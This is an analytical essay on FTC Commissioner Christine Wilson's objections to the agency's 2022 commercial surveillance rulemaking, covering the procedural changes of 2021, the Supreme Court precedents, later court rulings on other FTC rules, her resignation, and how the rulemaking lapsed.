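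The majority answered that the unfairness charge was a "straightforward application" of Section 5. They had a good case on the facts of Passport. Customers lost money, they had no easy way to know that others were paying less, and it is hard to see how consumers or competition gained. Phillips's worry about unlimited power also seems overstated, because the FTC must still prove substantial injury. It would struggle to prove that song recommendations cause such injury, and loyalty discounts have obvious benefits.

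But his point about the Fair Housing Act is harder to answer. Congress decided which groups, settings and defenses to include in each civil rights law, and a general FTC rule could override those choices. He also pointed out that the charge added nothing in practice to the Passport case, because the lending law already covered the conduct. Passport settled and agreed to pay $3.38 million in refunds, so no court tested the theory.

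Wilson's position in Passport fits well with her support for the ADPPA. Phillips found that Section 5 lacked a decision by Congress to ban discrimination and a list of protected characteristics, and the bill would have supplied both. Later Republicans took a similar view. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, rejected an unfair discrimination charge against another car dealer because Congress had not authorized the FTC to turn its unfairness power into "a comprehensive civil rights authority".

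There is less evidence of Wilson's view of artificial intelligence. In June 2022 the FTC voted 4–1, with Wilson concurring, to send Congress a report on using AI to combat harmful online content. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Report to Congress Using AI to Combat Online Harms*, the agency urged "great caution" about relying on AI for this purpose. Wilson's vote suggests that she accepted some concerns about AI's reliability, but it doesn't show that she wanted rules on automated decisions.

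### The majority's replies

The majority had a simple legal answer to the prevalence objection. The prevalence requirement applies when the FTC proposes a rule, and an advance notice comes earlier. The FTC said it wanted to build a public record of prevalent practices and asked for data and published research. It could therefore properly use the notice to ask how common algorithmic error is, and it would be odd to require the agency to know the answer first.

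Some critics treated the condition as if it already applied. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, argued that the FTC had to take several steps before the notice came close to satisfying Section 18. One was to define "commercial surveillance" better, since the term seemed to cover virtually all commercial uses of consumer data. That criticism is fair, but the duty to define unlawful practices specifically applies to the rule, not to an advance notice.

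Slaughter replied more broadly that any rule could reach only conduct already unlawful under Section 5. This important limit makes the length of the question list a poor guide to how far a final rule would go. It is less reassuring for practices that no court or FTC order has addressed. The FTC would decide in the rule itself whether those practices were unfair, so a company could not look to past cases to find out what was already unlawful.

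Her reply also leaves out the preventive requirements that Section 18 allows. If an FTC rule made companies certify the accuracy of their software, for instance, a company could break the rule by failing to certify a system that had never harmed anyone.

The majority had signaled their answer on discrimination before the notice. Phillips writes that Khan and Slaughter said in a joint statement in March 2022, in a case against another car dealer, that they wanted to treat disparate impact as unfair. This makes question 71 look less open than its wording suggests, and gives some support to Wilson's complaint that the majority had already made up their minds about certain practices.

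The rest of her objection is mostly about judgment. The majority could have started with data security, where it had the orders to show prevalence, and studied automated systems separately. Combining the subjects made the process longer and gave opponents more to attack. Hutnik and colleagues called the notice "broad and far-reaching" and thought it unlikely to produce a rule soon. But the FTC could have dropped subjects after reading the comments, and a narrow notice might have missed problems the agency didn't yet know about.

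As she was leaving the FTC, Wilson made a more precise objection of this kind to a proposed rule on negative options, which are sales terms that treat a customer's silence as consent, as in many subscriptions. HBW Insight's *In Parting FTC Shot, Wilson Pins Negative Option Proposal To Democrat Majority* quotes her as saying that the rule would cover misrepresentations about a product that were "wholly unrelated" to the subscription terms. She could identify the conduct she thought the rule should leave out because she had a draft to criticize. The August 2022 notice contained no draft rule, so she could object only to where its questions might lead.

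### Personalized pricing in 2026

A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing, which uses data about individuals to set the prices they pay. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, complained that the agency lacked evidence of a widespread problem.

In its 2022 notice, the FTC wrote that businesses "reportedly" use consumer data to set prices, citing press reports about Target and the insurer Allstate. It did not claim at the time to know how common the practice was, and it asked in question 61 how restrictions on automated systems would affect pricing.

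NetChoice's complaint has even less legal force than Wilson's did, because the prevalence condition applies to trade regulation rules, not policy statements. The FTC can explain how it reads Section 5 without showing a widespread pattern. But a policy statement has much less effect than a rule, since it doesn't expose companies to civil penalties for a first violation.

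## Procedure, the courts and the chair

A privacy rule would have had to get through the FTC's rulemaking process and then, almost certainly, a court challenge. Wilson expected problems at both stages.

### The July 2021 changes

The FTC has its own Rules of Practice for Section 18 rulemaking, which can add steps to those in the statute. On 1 July 2021, about two weeks after Khan became chair, the Democratic majority voted to revise them without first asking for public comment. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021) sets out the changes, most of which affect the informal hearing:

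- The FTC's chief administrative law judge used to be the chief presiding officer for these hearings. The chair now takes that role or gives it to someone else.
- The Commission, rather than the presiding officer, decides which disputed facts the hearing will cover and who may speak, cross-examine witnesses or submit rebuttals.
- A hearing can last no more than five days within a 30-day period, unless the Commission finds good cause to extend it.
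- The presiding officer can no longer compel people to attend, produce documents or answer written questions.
- FTC staff no longer have to publish a report that analyzes the evidence and recommends a final rule. The public also lost the chance to comment on that report and on the presiding officer's recommendations.

Wilson and Phillips (2021), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips*, argued that these changes would produce more rules but not better ones. They wrote that critics in the 1970s saw the presiding officer as a puppet of the agency's management, so Congress passed a law to make the officer independent. They thought the majority was undoing that independence by letting the chair pick the officer.

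Wilson and Phillips also worried that a majority could keep inconvenient facts off the list of disputed issues. Suppose the FTC proposed limits on targeted advertising, and a trade group disputed its estimate of the cost to small publishers. If the Commission left this dispute off the list, the group could still submit written comments but couldn't cross-examine anyone about the estimate. Wilson and Phillips warned that a court might strike down a rule for this kind of omission.

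Wilson and Phillips were responding to the *Statement of the Commission Regarding the Adoption of Revised Section 18 Rulemaking* (2021), in which the FTC's majority defended the changes. The majority argued that the agency had imposed many of these requirements on itself in the 1980s to discourage rulemaking, and that they caused delays the statute didn't require. The statute tells the FTC to avoid unnecessary costs and delay. The majority also pointed out that Section 18 would still give the public more opportunities to participate than ordinary federal rulemaking does.

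The majority had the better legal argument. The statute doesn't require a staff report, and it lets the Commission decide which disputed facts need a hearing. It requires that the chief presiding officer not answer to any other FTC official, but the chair arguably meets this condition because no one at the agency is above her. Still, it is odd to rely on a chair who wants a rule to protect the independence of the hearing on it.

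Wilson and Phillips were more persuasive about the staff report. They noted that staff normally write a final recommendation for the commissioners anyway, and that a public report should take no longer to draft. Dropping the public report therefore saved little work, though dropping the comment period did save time.

In her 2022 dissent, Wilson complained that the changes reduced public input and gave the chair alone significant authority over the proceedings. The second complaint is only partly right, because the Commission as a whole settles the disputed facts and the list of speakers. However, a chair with a reliable majority would have much the same control in practice.

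### The two Supreme Court cases

Wilson based her forecast about the courts partly on *West Virginia v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court had decided six weeks before the notice. The Court held that Congress had not authorized the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables.

The Supreme Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The Court was suspicious partly because the agency had found such a large power in a little-used provision of an old law, and partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs.

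Some of this reasoning could apply to a broad privacy rule. Such a rule might change how most online businesses make money, and the FTC hadn't used Section 18 to create a wholly new rule in decades. Congress had also considered many privacy bills without passing one. So the ADPPA's failure made an FTC rule look more necessary, but it could also have made such a rule easier to challenge.

Slaughter answered that Congress had expressly given the FTC the power to define unfair and deceptive practices. This is a strong reply to the view that the agency had no authority to make privacy rules at all. The FTC also had experience in the field, having brought privacy cases for more than two decades.

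But her answer doesn't settle whether a particular rule would be lawful. The Environmental Protection Agency also had express authority to regulate power plants, and it lost because of how it tried to use that authority. A rule requiring reasonable data security would probably have survived a court challenge, but a ban on most targeted advertising would have been much riskier, because the FTC would have been deciding whether to allow a whole business model that Congress had been debating.

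*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* gives Wilson less support. A lower court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency could not get this money under a section of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions. Lower courts had allowed such awards for decades, so the case does show that the justices would read the FTC's powers narrowly despite long practice.

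The decision, however, concerned the FTC's remedies, not its power to make rules. The Court noted that other parts of the Act already let the FTC seek money for consumers under certain conditions, one of which is the breach of a trade regulation rule. Slaughter therefore saw *AMG* as a reason to make more rules, and she was right that a rule would restore some of what the FTC had lost.

In her January speech *Governing is Hard*, Wilson (2022) said that the FTC had used Section 5 creatively to protect privacy but that the section "has limitations". She thought the agency should ask Congress for more authority where the section fell short. She also noted that the FTC had lost three appeals in the 1980s when it tried to stretch its powers over competition.

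### Later rulings on FTC rules

The FTC never wrote a commercial surveillance rule, so no court ruled on one. But courts struck down three other rules it adopted under Khan, and those decisions are the best available test of Wilson's forecast.

The closest comparison is the "click-to-cancel" rule of 2024, which the FTC also made under Section 18. It would have required companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. Wilson had objected to the proposal in her last weeks at the agency because she thought it covered too much.

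The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule in July 2025 for a different reason. If a proposed rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC had estimated that the effect would be smaller and skipped the analysis. The judge at the hearing found that the effect would exceed the threshold, but the FTC issued the final rule without doing the preliminary analysis. The court held that this had deprived businesses of a fair chance to comment.

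This procedural defect didn't result from the 2021 changes, but it supports a point Wilson and Phillips had made about them. The majority had described a 1980 law on FTC rulemaking as revisions "around the edges", and the two dissenters replied that its requirements were significant. One of the requirements they listed was the regulatory analysis that the FTC later skipped.

The same case is evidence against their fear that the chair would control the presiding officer. Khan chose an administrative law judge from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the judge ruled against the FTC on the most important number in the case. But the revised procedures would allow a future chair to choose someone less independent.

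A procedural defeat also leaves the FTC free to try again. JD Supra's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* reports that the agency issued a new advance notice eight months after the ruling. Comments were due on 13 April 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. By then Republicans led the FTC, so the party that had opposed the original rule was considering its own version.

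The Fifth Circuit's ruling on car dealers was also procedural. In January 2025 it struck down a rule against deceptive pricing and unwanted add-ons because the FTC had not issued an advance notice. The FTC argued that Congress had allowed a simpler process for car dealers, but the court held that the FTC's own Rules of Practice required the notice. A privacy rule wouldn't have had this problem, since the August 2022 document was an advance notice.

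The rule against noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor, is the only one of the three that failed because the FTC lacked authority. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas held that the FTC had no power to make substantive rules against unfair methods of competition. The judge also found the rule unreasonably broad because it banned nearly all noncompetes instead of targeting the harmful ones. A few days earlier, a judge in Florida had ruled that the ban probably raised a major question that Congress had not clearly let the FTC decide.

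The FTC appealed, but its leadership then changed, and City Journal, a conservative magazine, reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop the appeals. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), a rulemaking docket, covers the formal removal of the noncompete and car dealer rules and the return to the older subscription rule.

The noncompete case supports Wilson's general point that courts would be hostile to ambitious FTC rules. It is weaker evidence about privacy rules, because the FTC based the noncompete ban on a vague, disputed power over competition instead of Section 18. The Texas judge's objection that the ban was too broad is probably more relevant, because the FTC would have faced a similar objection if it had banned a common data practice outright when only some uses of it did harm.

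The FTC also completed some narrower Section 18 rules, including those against impersonating businesses or government agencies and against fake reviews, both of which took effect in 2024. These rules deal with conduct that almost everyone agrees is deceptive, and the FTC had brought many cases about it. This record suggests that a careful rule on data security could have survived, but that a rule covering most of the notice's 95 questions would have been at serious risk.

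### What Khan had said

Wilson's last misgiving was about Khan herself. She wrote that Khan's public statements gave her no basis to believe the chair would try to keep a proposed rule within the FTC's powers. She added that Khan seemed unconcerned about the damage overreach could do to the agency and ultimately to consumers.

One of the statements Wilson cited came from a conference at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center on 22 April 2022. Koenig (2022), in *FTC's Khan More Worried About Inaction Than Blowback*, reported that Khan thought being too permissive about mergers and anticompetitive conduct was much more dangerous than risking a backlash from courts and Congress.

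ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication, later printed an abridged transcript. In it, Khan said the FTC still lived with the "ghost of the 70s", when bold action led to a political backlash and efforts to cut its funding. She thought the agency had become too cautious as a result, and that if it did too little, Congress might see it as irrelevant and the public might lose faith in it.

Khan also said that she didn't measure success by "a 100 percent court record". If enforcers thought a company was breaking the law but current law made the case difficult, she saw a large benefit in suing anyway, because even if they lost, Congress would learn that it needed to change the law.

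Wilson also cited *30 Minutes With Lina Khan*, a 2021 New York magazine profile that ran online under a headline to the effect that Khan wasn't worried about going too far. In it, Khan says that her tenure represents change "in a whole host of dimensions" and that change can be hard.

These statements show that Khan would accept more legal risk than Wilson would, but not that Khan would ignore the limits on the FTC's power. Khan's Chicago remarks were about antitrust lawsuits, in which a judge would decide whether the law had been broken.

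Applying the same approach to rules is still worrying, because a rule takes years to make and companies may spend a lot of money preparing for it before a court strikes it down. A lost lawsuit, by contrast, mostly affects the parties, and Congress may learn something from it.

Khan's statement on the notice was fairly restrained. She called lawmakers' recent progress on privacy legislation encouraging and said the public comments could at least be a resource for them. But she questioned whether procedural protections were enough, and suggested that the more basic question was whether companies should be allowed to collect certain data at all. Someone who already distrusted her could reasonably take this as a sign that she wanted a broad rule.

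Khan's FTC proposed a noncompete ban five months later, which makes Wilson's suspicion look more justified. City Journal argues that Khan chose to ban nearly all noncompetes partly to establish the FTC's rulemaking authority. If so, she was willing to test the limits of her power with a very broad rule.

Khan may not have been the right person to focus on. Bedoya credited Slaughter with the idea for the privacy rulemaking, which Khan then took up. Khan also had only one of five votes, so any rule would have needed the support of two other commissioners.

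### Wilson's resignation

On 14 February 2023 Wilson announced in the Wall Street Journal that she would resign. In the article, which she called her "noisy exit", she expanded the brief criticism of Khan in her dissent into a general charge of lawlessness. MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Announces Resignation, Cites 'Abuse Of Power' By Chair* quotes her as accusing Khan of "willful disregard of congressionally imposed limits on agency jurisdiction" and of defying legal precedent.

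Wilson's main examples came from competition policy. According to *Republican regulator rips Lina Khan in 'noisy exit'* (Bove, 2023), she argued that Khan should have stayed out of a case about a Meta acquisition because Khan had earlier said that the company should not be allowed to buy anything else. Wilson also accused her Democratic colleagues of redacting parts of her dissent on Khan's participation to spare Khan embarrassment.

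Wilson again cited *West Virginia v. EPA*, writing in a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green that the proposed noncompete ban defied the decision. The advocacy group Public Citizen called this "a complete misreading" and accused her of presenting policy disagreements as complaints about process. The Florida ruling later took a view close to Wilson's, so her reading was at least reasonable. Public Citizen had a stronger case that much of the dispute was about policy, since Wilson and Khan disagreed about the purpose of antitrust law.

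Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya said in a joint response that they respected Wilson's "devotion to her beliefs" and wished her well. In a speech two days after her announcement, Bedoya praised her work on privacy and said he had sought her out every week to collaborate on it. But he said, "I do not recognize the commission she has described," and predicted that time would prove him right.

Bedoya and Wilson were partly talking about different things. He described a colleague he had worked well with on children's privacy, while most of her complaints were about antitrust and Khan. The later court rulings can't settle whether Khan acted in bad faith, because an agency can lose a case after an honest mistake about its powers.

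### How the rulemaking ended

The FTC extended the comment deadline for the privacy notice by a month, to 21 November 2022, and received more than 11,000 comments. It never published a proposed rule.

The size of the task is a more likely explanation for the lack of a proposed rule than opposition within the agency. Phillips had left in October 2022, and for about a year after Wilson's departure the notice's three supporters were the only commissioners, so they could have proposed a rule without a dissent. But they would have had to turn 95 questions and thousands of comments into specific prohibitions, with evidence that each practice was widespread and an analysis of the costs.

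The notice's supporters lost control of the agency in 2025. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, replaced Khan as chair in January, and President Trump fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March. In a later talk described by Harvard Law School, Khan said that most of the lawsuits filed under her leadership were continuing. The privacy rulemaking was easier to abandon than those lawsuits because it had no defendant, judge or deadline.

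The FTC does not appear to have formally closed the commercial surveillance rulemaking. The law firm Venable lists it as "Proposed" in a table of FTC rulemakings, which is misleading because the agency never got past the advance notice. Ferguson ended five requests for public comment in January 2025, including one on surveillance pricing. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025), these dated from the last days of the Biden administration, so they did not include the 2022 notice.

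The current FTC is unlikely to take up the notice's questions on automated decisions. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its plans for new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). He left open the possibility of rules on other subjects.

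In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a different privacy document from Khan's time as chair, a 2021 policy statement on data breaches by health apps. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* cites Wilson's September 2021 dissent and one by Phillips, but only to show that the policy was contentious when the agency issued it. The FTC said it withdrew the policy because it had provided little benefit, a 2024 rule had superseded it, and withdrawal fitted the administration's aim of reducing regulation and the agency's own preference for limiting informal guidance. The FTC took no position on Wilson's objections to the 2022 notice.
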